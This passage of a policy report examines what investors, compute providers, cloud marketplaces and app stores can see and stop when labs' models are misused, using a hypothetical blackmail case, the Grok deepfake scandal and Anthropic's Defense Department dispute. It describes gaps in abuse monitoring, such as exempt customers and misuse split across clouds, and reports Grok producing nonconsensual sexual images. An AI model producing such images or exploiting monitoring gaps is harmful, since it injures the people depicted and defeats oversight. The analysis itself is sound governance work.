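- Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025: Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, but this had not grown into control, so there was no new merger to investigate.

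Microsoft never had the right to elect an OpenAI director, so the Microsoft decision is good evidence that money and computing power can give an investor a say in a lab's strategy without any votes. The Google decision is weaker evidence for the opposite. The OECD's standards count many things as leverage that would not be material influence in a merger case, such as a serious conversation with the chief executive.

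### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

OpenAI's investors had almost no formal power. They had invested in a subsidiary of a nonprofit, whose directors had a duty to its mission. OpenAI had advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". Reuters reported that some considered suing, but it wasn't clear that they had a case.

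OpenAI's investors did have something the staff wanted. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Sam Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to run a new AI unit. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men and wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

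Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff frightened the board because Microsoft could have carried it out. It had the computers, the cash and a licence to OpenAI's technology, whereas a financial investor with the same stake would have had only the cash. The employees' willingness to leave mattered at least as much, and without it the directors might have held out.

Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while regulators were studying the partnership. The crisis also started OpenAI's effort to restructure, as Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* notes, and so led indirectly to shareholders' current power to dismiss some directors.

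These events don't show that investors can make a lab more careful. The investors wanted to keep the company intact and bring back the chief executive, and nearly the whole staff wanted the same. An investor asking for a delayed release would be asking employees and management to give something up, and could expect much less help from them.

### When investors press for less caution

In 2026, investors got involved in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Reuters reported in March that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that some venture investors were pressing Anthropic to calm things down. As far as the reports show, the investors were worried about damage to the business.

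Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and in August a federal court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company by designating it a supply chain risk, according to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Despite the investors' unease, Anthropic had raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. The company could risk disappointing some of its shareholders because so many other investors wanted to buy in.

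The same abundance of money protects a lab from investors who want more caution. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women into sexualised images and spread them on X. This was similar to what the invented blackmailer did, but much more public. On 6 January, with the scandal in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. Most of the investors had presumably committed their money before the story broke. If any of them raised the images with the company, they did so privately. xAI restricted the feature later that month, after regulators in several countries intervened.

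### One billion dollars out of thirty

Suppose a lab is raising $30 billion and investors have offered $60 billion. A fund is supplying $1 billion, or 3.3% of the round. If the round values the lab at $1 trillion, the fund will own 0.1% of it. The fund asks the lab to finish its filter before releasing the next image model. Finishing the filter would cost $50 million and take three weeks.

If the lab refuses and the fund walks away, other investors are still offering $59 billion for $30 billion of shares. The lab gives the fund's place to the next investor in the queue and loses perhaps a few days, so the threat alone shouldn't persuade it to spend $50 million. The round would fall short only if investors offering more than $30 billion in total withdrew, which is over thirty times what this fund brings.

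The fund can still get things that are easy for the lab to provide, such as the results of misuse tests, prompt notice of serious incidents, or a yearly meeting with the head of safety. A sensible lab would agree to most of these to avoid an argument. The fund should ask before it signs, because afterwards the lab already has the money.

An investor has much more influence when it acts with others. If twenty funds of the same size make the same request and all withdraw when the lab refuses, the lab still has $40 billion on offer and can fill the round. But it has fewer investors to choose from and may have to accept a lower price from all of them. A price 3% lower would mean $900 million less for the same shares, far more than the filter would cost. Keeping the twenty together is difficult because any fund that leaves the group can buy shares the others refused. A group that includes the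 lead investor, who negotiates the terms for the whole round, would need fewer members.

When an investor buys in can matter more than how much it invests. Suppose the same fund had put $20 million into the lab's first round of $100 million, when few others were interested. Because it was supplying a fifth of the money, it could reasonably have asked for a board seat, regular information and a written policy on sexual images. It would still have had those rights when the lab no longer needed its money, although many such rights end when a company lists its shares, as the preferred investors' seat at Anthropic did. An early investor also has to choose which safeguards to request years before anyone knows what the models can do.

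If the fund's owner also supplies a tenth of the lab's computing power, the lab has to take the request much more seriously. The lab could replace the billion dollars in a week, but replacing the data centres would take months or years. However, such an investor has other reasons to want the lab to grow. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google will collect that money only if Anthropic can pay, so an investor in that position may be reluctant to ask for a three-week delay.

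## What can a compute provider or reseller see and stop?

An investor that also runs a lab's data centres can threaten to withdraw computing capacity the lab can't quickly replace. That power helps the women in the blackmail case only if the supplier learns what is happening and can stop the blackmailer without cutting off everyone else. A compute provider can shut down a great deal but sees almost nothing of what people do with a model. A cloud company that runs the model for customers may see their requests, and can close one account without affecting the others.

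### What a lab's landlord can see

When a lab rents capacity, the provider knows who the lab is, how it pays, how many chips it uses and for how long. It can also measure electricity use and network traffic, and from those it can probably tell whether the lab is training a model or running one for customers. The lab's own software handles prompts (the requests people send to a model), which normally arrive encrypted at machines the lab controls, so the provider doesn't learn who sent them or what the model answered.

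Suppose the blackmailer makes 1,000 images, and each takes one chip five seconds. That is about 1.4 hours of one chip's time. A lab renting 100,000 chips uses 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so the images would account for less than a millionth of one day's bill, and nobody could find them in the billing records.

The provider could ask to look inside the machines, but a lab has good reason to refuse. The machines hold the trained model, which is the lab's most valuable asset and one that a rival or foreign government would like to steal. So a pure compute provider will usually learn of a harm the way the public does, from a newspaper or a victim's lawyer.

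### What it can stop

A provider has its best chance to influence the lab before it signs the contract. It can require the lab to keep certain safeguards and report serious incidents, and the reports give the provider some of the information it lacks. During the contract, it can withhold extra capacity until the lab fixes a problem, or suspend the service.

The OECD suggests that once a company has sold a product, it can look for influence in the services an AI system needs to run, such as customer support, updates and running servers. This suits a reseller that hosts a model better than a compute provider that rents a data center to a lab. The OECD's other measures against misuse include refusing particular users, limiting how much each can produce, filtering outputs and banning certain uses. All of these require the company to tell one user or use from another, which the compute provider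 can't do.

Suspension is also less effective if the lab has several suppliers. For example, a lab might rent 2,000 megawatts of computing in equal parts from four companies, and use half to serve customers and half to train new models. If one supplier switched off its 500 megawatts, the lab could move the work around, keep serving every customer and train at half the previous rate. The suspension would delay the lab's research by months, but the blackmailer could keep using the model. If the lab had only one supplier, suspension would take the model offline for everyone, including hospitals and schools that did nothing wrong.

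Suspending a lab would also hurt the supplier, which would lose the lab's payments and may find it hard to refill a data centre built for one large tenant at the same price. Because each side can hurt the other badly, a threat to suspend over one misused filter is hard to believe. Delaying the next expansion would cost the supplier less, so the lab would probably take that threat more seriously.

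A seller could also reserve the right to take capacity back if the lab's models do serious harm. This would give the seller real influence over the lab, but much would depend on who decides what counts as harm. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power. SiliconSnark (2026) points out that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" about ninety days earlier. SpaceX also owns xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. If SpaceX switched off the chips on safety grounds, it would be hard to tell whether it was protecting the public or xAI's business.

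### Who reads the prompts on a cloud marketplace

The big cloud companies run marketplaces where customers can use models from many labs. Amazon has Bedrock, Microsoft has Foundry, and Google has one inside Google Cloud. In these marketplaces the cloud partner is much closer to the customer, but how much the partner and the lab each see depends on the model and the cloud. The table draws on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customer information from Google Cloud and Microsoft, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Fable is Anthropic's strongest generally available line of Claude models.

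| Model and marketplace | Who checks for abuse | What reaches the lab | Who can avoid storage or human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's software, then possibly its staff | No prompts or answers | Companies eligible for an Anthropic programme |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Software from Google and Anthropic, then possibly Google's staff | Prompts and answers | Projects that the lab approves |
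| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft's software, then possibly its staff | No prompts or answers | Larger customers that Microsoft approves |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, which runs the service itself | Prompts and answers | Companies eligible for Anthropic's exemptions |

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and promises customers that OpenAI can't see their prompts. With Claude, Microsoft handles logins and billing, while Anthropic operates the model and processes the data. So it would be reasonable to expect Anthropic to notice if a customer misused Claude through Foundry, and Microsoft to notice if a customer misused GPT.

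The software is similar everywhere. It scores prompts and answers for harmful content, blocks some at once, and looks for repeated patterns that suggest a customer is breaking the rules. On Foundry, an AI model reviews a sample of the suspicious exchanges before any employee sees them. Amazon may email account holders to ask what they are doing, and can suspend a customer that breaks the terms or doesn't reply. Its firmest measures are against sexual images of children, which it may block, review and report to the authorities. The women in the blackmail case are adults, so their images would fall under the ordinary checks.

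The rules that the software enforces also vary. Amazon looks for breaches of its own terms and the lab's. Anthropic's commercial terms govern the use of Claude on Google Cloud, and Google's monitoring enforces them. Microsoft applies its own code of conduct to OpenAI's models, but for many other labs' models on Foundry it refers customers to the model's licence. The blackmailer would have broken all of these rules. The differences matter more for uses that one company forbids and another allows, such as some military uses.

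Google monitors the strongest models from other labs more closely than most of its own. It stores every prompt and answer from Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra for up to 30 days, but for most of its own models it stores prompts only after its software has flagged something. The stricter treatment seems to come partly from the labs, since Google says Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to share their data with it. If a model is in enough demand, its lab can apparently make demands of a cloud company several times its size.

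### How a lab loses sight of its own model

When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Amazon Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use it only if they let Amazon send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and let people review them. Prompts to all earlier models had stayed inside Amazon's systems, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Companies in regulated industries found this requirement hard to accept, and by November AWS's *Data retention* described a different arrangement, in which Amazon does the reviewing that Anthropic requires and shares nothing with Anthropic.

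Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse involves many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so a provider that checks each request separately and then deletes it will miss the pattern. The same problem arises across clouds. A group that splits a cyberattack between accounts on Amazon, Google and Microsoft may look harmless on each. Only Anthropic could put the three parts together, but it doesn't receive Amazon's part.

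The new arrangement is still stricter than the one for older models. Amazon keeps no data from customers using Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, so anyone who wanted to leave no record could choose it. Anthropic's rules for its strongest models apply on every platform that offers those models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists them by name, and the company applies the rules only to models it considers riskier than earlier generations.

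Blocking a model altogether is much simpler than monitoring how customers use it. InfoQ reports that in the same June, Amazon revoked its customers' access to Fable 5 at Anthropic's request, after the US government issued an export control directive. The model came back on 1 July. A lab and its cloud partner can therefore remove a model from a marketplace within days when both companies agree to, but they usually lack the information they would need to remove a single customer instead.

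### Who can opt out

All three cloud companies exempt some customers from part of the monitoring. Google's standard system doesn't store the prompts of customers with a Master Agreement, the kind of contract that large organisations negotiate. Microsoft lets the customers it manages directly apply for "modified" monitoring. If it approves them, it doesn't store their exchanges for abuse monitoring and its staff don't read them. Software may still check the exchanges as they happen, and Microsoft can slow down or suspend an account if it sees severe or repeated abuse. But Microsoft concedes that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

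There are decent reasons for these exemptions. A law firm has to protect its clients' secrets, and a drug company's reports may contain patients' data. Large customers are also easier to identify than an unknown person who signs up with a credit card, and they have more to lose from breaking a contract.

Cloud companies still end up watching small customers more closely than large ones. The blackmailer's small company, on standard terms, would be fully monitored, while a ministry or multinational that could do far more damage might be exempt. Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200 show that a supplier can know who its customer is and still miss what the customer is doing.

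Anthropic's replacement for its 30-day rule has a similar weakness. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 companies, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches the data for signs of serious misuse and reports them to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. That should work well against the dangers Anthropic's customers worry about, such as a rogue employee or a thief using stolen passwords. It would do little if the customer's managers had approved the misuse, because the warning would go to them. Anthropic says that its usage policy and immediate checks still apply to these customers and that it can withdraw the exemption, so it keeps some protection against that case.

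### Two companies with half the evidence each

A small reseller usually gets its model from one of these marketplaces. In the blackmail case, the cloud company that hosts the model might see a series of sexual images coming from the reseller's account, but it would not know who requested them, because its customer is the reseller. The reseller knows the blackmailer's name, address and bank card, but it has not seen the images unless it keeps and checks its customers' requests.

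Either company could supply the missing information with one message. If the cloud company told the reseller which requests looked like abuse and when they arrived, the reseller could match them to a customer and close the account within the hour. Amazon's terms make the account holder responsible for what its end users do, and its emails to account holders are a step toward this. But a reseller that ignores such an email risks losing access for all its customers, so it has a reason to reply quickly and perhaps to say as little as possible.

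Closing the account wouldn't recover the pictures, of course. It would stop new ones, at least until the blackmailer signed up somewhere else.

### Grok on X and in the app stores

Visibility was hardly a problem in the Grok scandal, because the images were public. In late December 2025, Grok began fulfilling large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted on X, the social network owned by Grok's maker, xAI. One example was a request to put a woman in a transparent bikini. Fortune (2026) reports that the nonprofit AI Forensics analysed 20,000 of Grok's images from the week after Christmas and found that about 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

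X at first blamed its users, saying on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. A critic quoted by Michigan Public (2026) answered that the images would not exist without the tool. He was right about this case. xAI built the model, ran it and published the results on its own network, so it could not blame a distant customer. Late on 8 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune that the price of a month's subscription would not stop anyone.

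The next day, three US senators wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove both X and Grok from their app stores. In the letter, which Senator Wyden's office published, they wrote that ignoring X's conduct "would make a mockery of your moderation practices". The argument was well aimed because both companies defend their control over apps partly by saying it keeps users safe.

iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* reports that neither company answered in public. But in a letter to the senators that NBC News obtained in April, Apple said it had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and had reviewed their changes. It decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not. Apple then rejected Grok's update and warned that it could remove the app, according to MacTech (2026). The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports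 that Apple approved a later version.

So a partner that never saw a prompt got a lab to make changes by refusing an update. This is among the clearest examples so far of a distribution partner using its leverage over a harm like the one in the blackmail case. How much the threat achieved is less certain, because regulators in several countries were pressing xAI at the same time, and the restrictions X announced in mid-January on sexualised images of real people applied in some cases only where such images are illegal. Removing the app would also have left Grok available on the web.

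Apple can also be criticised for how it ended the matter, because it decided alone and in secret that Grok was good enough. The OECD advises developers to set a high bar for bringing back a system that has shown it can cause harm, with thorough testing and ideally some outside involvement. That advice fits a gatekeeper too. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED searched hundreds of public Grok links in June and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos that their subjects had not agreed to. Apple may have judged only the app and not the website, but a user would see little difference.

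Google was in an awkward position because, according to Michigan Public, its own new image model and OpenAI's could also edit photographs to put people in bikinis. But Grok differed in that it published its images to a social network, and Ajder thought its safeguards were still weaker than its rivals' in June.

The companies behind xAI's computing said nothing publicly. The Atlantic approached Nvidia, Google, Apple, Oracle, AMD and major investors, and none commented, according to *The latest on Grok’s gross AI deepfakes problem*. Apple's example shows that silence doesn't prove inaction, but outsiders, including the women in the pictures, can't know about or give credit for private pressure that a company never discloses.

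Oracle bore the most responsibility among the suppliers because it was both a reseller and a compute provider. In June 2025 Oracle (2025) announced that it would sell Grok models to its own cloud customers and that xAI would use its data centres to train and run later versions. The announcement promoted a language model for business tasks, so the abuse on X may not have involved the service Oracle sold. But if Oracle's machines trained or ran the model behind the images, Oracle was linked to the harm and had a duty to use its influence with xAI.

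It probably had little power to stop the images. Musk's company had its own data centres, and by May it had enough capacity to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Nvidia had even less control over chips it had already sold, although it could have raised the matter before the next order. The app stores were far less involved with Grok technically than its chip and cloud suppliers, but they were in a much better position to act quickly.

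### Government networks

Public bodies, especially armies and intelligence services, are the hardest customers to check. Microsoft has a separate cloud for American government agencies, Azure Government. As of July 2025, Microsoft told customers there that it had not switched on all of its abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models, and that they were responsible for taking reasonable measures to detect misuse. Automatic filters stayed on by default, but an agency could apply to change them.

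This arrangement is sensible for a tax office, which has its own auditors and holds taxpayers' files that outsiders shouldn't read. But it also means that an agency accused of unlawful surveillance monitors itself.

Classified networks restrict a supplier's view further because they are cut off from the internet. The supplier's ordinary staff can't connect to them, and employees with security clearances may see what happens but be barred from reporting it to their managers. The supplier can't rely on news reports either, since secret operations tend to become public late or never. The people harmed may not know that a model was involved.

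Stopping a use is no easier than seeing it. A cloud company can suspend an ordinary customer remotely, but on an isolated network it may need the customer's cooperation to change anything. The customer in this case can also write the rules, withhold other contracts and use the law against its supplier.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

These issues all came up in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which wanted the company to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Claude had reached the military largely through other companies. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude in Palantir's software, running on Amazon's cloud.

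The talks over new contract terms collapsed on 27 February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of defence contractors' work for the department.

In the lawsuit that followed, the government argued, among other things, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. In March an Anthropic executive told the court that the company could do neither. He said that once the military had Claude running, Anthropic could not log in or see what military users typed, and could update the model only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider.

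This was a good defence against the charge of sabotage, but it also showed how little Anthropic could do to enforce its own limits. It couldn't see whether anyone broke them, and it couldn't have switched the model off if it had found out. Before handing Claude over, it could train it to refuse certain tasks, which may stop a blatant request. But a request to summarise one intercepted conversation doesn't show whether a million others are in the queue. For the rest, Anthropic depended on the customer's promise, which explains why it fought so hard over the wording of a clause.

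The companies in between were better placed to know how Claude was being used. Palantir built the software in which analysts used it, so it must have known roughly what kinds of task the model was for. Amazon ran the machines, and would have known how heavily the military used them but probably not for what. An update needed two approvals, one of them Amazon's, which gave Amazon some practical control over the model. Amazon has not said whether it considered using that control. Palantir had its own business with the department to protect.

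The government, meanwhile, put pressure on Anthropic through the delivery chain. The label forced contractors to choose between Claude and military work wherever the two overlapped. It could have frightened partners into dropping Claude entirely, which might have harmed Anthropic more than losing the contract. But partners kept selling Claude, and in November 2026 Anthropic still listed its newest general model on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces. A partner that keeps selling a lab's model under that kind of pressure is supporting the lab's right to set limits, whatever the partner's commercial motives.

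Anthropic later won in court, but the military had already turned to other suppliers. Within hours of the February announcement, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department and accepted use for all lawful purposes, subject to limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that it said were in the contract. It said its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety checks it operated, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved.

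If that works as OpenAI described it, the company can see more of what its military customer does than Anthropic could, and can perhaps block a request. That is useful even with a weaker clause, since a strict limit does little for a lab that can't tell when someone crosses it. But the cleared employees would be bound by the same secrecy rules as everyone else on the network. They could object to others with clearance, but they might not be allowed to tell OpenAI's board, its investors or the cloud company why.

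## What checks can reasonably be expected of an investor?

An investor sees even less of how people use a model than the cloud company running it does. The fund that owns four percent of the lab could not have found the blackmailer, and neither the UN nor the OECD expects it to try. But the fund can find out whether the lab looks for customers like him and what it does when it finds one. That takes most investors a few days a year, though an investor about to put billions into the lab would need about ten weeks.

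### How much effort is enough

According to the OECD, how much a company should do to reduce a risk depends on its size, its involvement, the severity of the harm, its place in the value chain, its technical skill and its leverage. An investor with little leverage may therefore achieve less than a large one, but it should still look for risks.

Large investors have to rank their holdings. NBIM, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, owns shares in about 7,200 companies, according to ThePrint. NBIM's *Long-term value* reports that in 2025 it discussed governance and sustainability with 815 of them, which made up 61% of the value of its shares. Meeting the biggest holdings first makes sense for protecting the fund's money, but ranking by severity and likelihood of harm, as the OECD asks, can produce a different order. For example, a tiny stake in a company whose app undresses people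 in photographs would rank near the bottom by value but near the top by harm, while a large listed lab should rank high on both.

Ranking companies has also become easier. When the Norwegian National Contact Point ruled on NBIM in 2013, it accepted that nobody could study 7,000 companies one by one. NBIM now uses language models to screen every company it owns, according to Chief Investment Officer's *World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management*. Such software can miss things or repeat false allegations, so someone still has to read what it flags. But a large fund can hardly claim now that it had no way to notice a widely reported scandal.

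### From a portfolio review to a vote against directors

The OECD's AI guidance contains one box of ten suggestions for investors. They begin with the investor's own analysis of its holdings, which should include harm to other people. The investor should also talk to those who might be affected. For the four-percent fund, that could mean talking to a charity that supports victims of image abuse, which would probably hear about a badly filtered model long before the problem appeared in the lab's accounts.

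The investor then raises its concerns with the company, asks how the company does its own due diligence, and requests further action. The OECD also suggests asking companies for a clear reason for adopting AI, though this question suits a bank or a retailer better than a lab. Other suggestions include coordinating with other investors, helping to improve market standards and signing public pledges. Signing a pledge is the easiest of these and would probably help the women in the blackmail case the least.

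If talking isn't enough, the investor can file a shareholder resolution. If that fails too, the OECD suggests that the investor consider voting against board members, or selling its shares if its mandate allows. An investor that sells or excludes a company because of poor due diligence should say so publicly.

The OECD notes that early-stage investors often have particular influence because they help shape what a young company becomes. It doesn't say how long an investor should spend on each step before moving to the next, which is what an investor under pressure most needs to know.

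### Six things to ask a lab

The OECD guidance also lists six items of information that suppliers of inputs, including investors, should gather from a developer they have flagged as high-risk. The left column of the table paraphrases these items. The other columns apply them to the lab in the blackmail case, which released its image model before finishing the filter for sexual images of real people.

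| What to ask about | A weak answer | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments to standards on responsible AI | A page of principles | The standards it has signed, and the executive who answers for them |
| Serious harms and risks it has identified | "Misuse is a risk" | A list that includes sexual images of real people, with the number of reports in the past year |
| How it decides what to deal with first | "We take every risk seriously" | Written criteria, and an example of a risk that had to wait |
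| What it has done or plans to do | "We are improving our safeguards" | A date for the finished filter, and the name of whoever can hold back a release |
| How it tracks results | The number of requests it blocked | The share of test attempts that get past the filter |
| Remedy | A button for reporting abuse | How quickly it closes accounts, and what help it gives the women in the pictures |

The question about results is the easiest to answer misleadingly. Suppose outside testers try 1,000 times in spring and again in autumn to get a sexual image of a real person out of the model. If 200 attempts succeed in spring and 10 in autumn, the filter's failure rate has fallen from 20% to 1%. A lab that reports blocking 50,000 requests a month gives an investor much less information, because that number rises both when the filter improves and when more people try to abuse the model.

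If a lab refuses to answer, the OECD suggests using academic studies, safety ratings, NGO reports and assessments shared by other companies, while continuing to press the lab for information. An investor can do most of this without the lab's permission, so it can still carry out checks after a refusal, though with worse evidence.

### Judging the lab instead of its customers

The OECD calls a company a control point if it is a key point of visibility or leverage in a value chain. Such companies are few, deal with many others, and usually face regulation or audits already. The OECD names chip makers, foundation model providers and very large online platforms as possible examples in AI. An investor can check whether a control point does its own due diligence instead of investigating everyone beyond it.

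Checking a lab takes an investor far less time than checking each of its customers. Suppose a lab has 300,000 business customers. An investor that spent one hour checking each one would need about 170 people working for a year, and every other investor would have to repeat the work. If twenty investors each spent 40 hours checking the lab instead, the total would be 800 hours.

The OECD claims only that this gives "some comfort", and an investor has good reasons not to rely on it too heavily. An audit of a lab's cybersecurity, for example, doesn't cover fake nude images, so the investor has to check what the auditors examined. The lab may also see only part of what its customers do. When Amazon runs Claude for its own cloud customers, the prompts don't reach Anthropic, so an investor in Anthropic should ask what Amazon has agreed to report.

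Each party may also rely on another to catch misuse. The investor trusts the lab to check its resellers, the lab trusts the resellers to check their customers, and the resellers trust the lab's safeguards to stop whatever they miss. A customer using the model for blackmail could then go unchecked. An investor can test for this by asking the lab to describe a real customer it cut off in the past year, how it found out about the customer, and how long that took.

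### What counts as a result

The OECD's guidance includes one example of investors getting results by acting together. From 2022, the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI approached 44 companies that had published no principles for developing or using AI. The companies came from a list of 150 that the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks businesses on social issues, had assessed in 2021. By the alliance's 2023 assessment, 14 more companies had announced principles, bringing the total to 47, or 31% of the list.

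The OECD credits the investors with helping. That seems likely, but ChatGPT was released in November 2022, between the two assessments, and some of the 14 would surely have published something anyway.

A set of principles shows that someone senior approved a text, and it gives outsiders a useful standard to hold the company to. It doesn't show that the company tested a model, turned down a customer or delayed a release. Microsoft's terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians while an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian calls on Microsoft's servers. By 2026 investors in the big cloud companies had largely moved on to asking whether the companies followed their principles.

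### Investors' own rules

*AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) compares three of the pension funds that have written AI into their voting rules. San Francisco's public employees' fund and Vermont's pension investment commission both want companies to disclose the board's role in overseeing AI and to train their directors. Either may vote against directors when poor oversight of AI materially harms shareholders. Under these rules, the blackmail would count against the lab's directors only if it cost shareholders money. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, also considers the harm AI does to others, an approach much closer to the OECD's.

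Diligent, a governance software company, presents a framework on its website to help investors decide where to start. It ranks companies by their role in the AI value chain, their dependence on AI and how their sector uses it. Investors then look more closely at the governance, strategy, risk management and reporting of companies of medium or high significance, which would include any frontier lab.

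Venture funds are harder to judge, because private companies don't publish how their investors vote. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024) advises direct investors to press the boards of their companies for principles, policies and accountability on AI, and asset owners, such as pension funds, to encourage their investment partners. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show what any venture fund has done.

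The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported investor network, lists shareholder proposals and voting campaigns in a public database. It takes no position on them, so a member fund has to decide for itself how to vote on proposals about customer misuse.

### Votes at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet

The best public evidence comes from listed companies that back the labs. The Amazon figures in the table come from ICCR's *Shareholder Proposals Appearing on the 2022 Amazon Proxy Ballot* (2022), ICCR (2023) and PRI's *Report on Customer Due Diligence at AMAZON.COM, INC*. ICCR is a coalition of mostly religious investors. Microsoft published its own results, and the Alphabet percentage is calculated from the vote counts in TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board*.

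| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2022 | Report on customer due diligence | 40.3% |
| Amazon, 2023 | The same, by an independent third party | 34.2% |
| Amazon, apparently 2024 | Report on customer due diligence | 16.8% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether its due diligence deals with customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.5% |
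| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 13.4% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Human rights due diligence in conflict zones | About 4.5% |

Alphabet's founders have about half the company's votes. If they opposed the proposal, about a tenth of the other votes supported it, which is higher than the overall figure but still far below Microsoft's result.

*Resolution Rejections* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) notes that four fund managers (BlackRock, Fidelity, State Street and Vanguard) together own more than 21% of Amazon. Their votes alone can account for most of the gap between 15% and 40% support for a shareholder resolution. Much of their money is in index funds, so managers that say they can do little about the companies in an index can still have considerable influence by voting at the annual meeting.

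Average support for shareholder proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises investors on voting, thinks shareholders are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI got 3.7% support.

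NBIM has followed a similar rule. According to its published voting intentions, it may oppose a proposal if the company has no significant gaps in how it manages or reports the risk. It supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 the year before, according to IPE (2026). In 2026, however, it backed all three shareholder proposals at Palantir, which sells targeting software, and five of ten motions at Meta. A shareholder quoted by Investor Advocates for Social Justice says 56% of Palantir's non-insider investors voted for a human rights impact assessment. Investors seem more willing to ask about customers when the customers' business is obviously dangerous.

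Some investors opposed the Microsoft proposal because of its politics. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, described it as aligned with the movement to boycott Israel (ADL 2025). The request concerned misuse by customers in general, but its supporters have relied heavily on Gaza as an example, and some shareholders probably voted on that issue. A fund that wants better due diligence could avoid this dispute by asking the same question about every government customer.

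Shareholders can also lose the chance to vote. American companies may leave out a repeated proposal that got less than 5% support on its only vote, 15% after two votes or 25% after three. A proposal on customer due diligence at Amazon got 16.8%, below the 25% threshold. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, said it would stop reviewing most companies' requests to exclude proposals. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none reached a vote. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve, and four reached a vote.

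A shareholder proposal asked Amazon to report on whether its sales of AI and cloud services match its own principles for responsible AI, according to PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, but shareholders never got to vote on it. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026) reports that a group of investors and NGOs then urged shareholders to vote against four directors over the exclusion of this and other proposals. This is the escalation the OECD describes, from talking with a company, to filing a resolution, to voting against the board.

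The resolution stage may soon disappear in the United States. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), proposed on 16 September 2026, would abolish the federal rule that requires companies to put shareholders' proposals on the ballot, and leave the matter to state law and each company's own rules. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Without the rule, investors in other companies would depend more on private meetings, and Storebrand Asset Management's *Sustainable Investment Review Q3 2026* (2026) already describes a shift in that direction. Outsiders can't see what happens in those meetings, so it would be harder to tell which investors press companies and which don't.

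### A plan for an index fund

The OECD gives no hours, so the figures in these three plans are rough guesses.

Suppose a manager runs index funds that hold 3,000 companies, and employs six people to deal with them. Software searches the news and NGO reports for all 3,000. Six companies turn out to develop frontier models or own large parts of labs that do, and each gets 40 hours a year:

- 10 hours reading the lab's safety reports and any outside tests
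- 10 hours talking to researchers and groups that help victims
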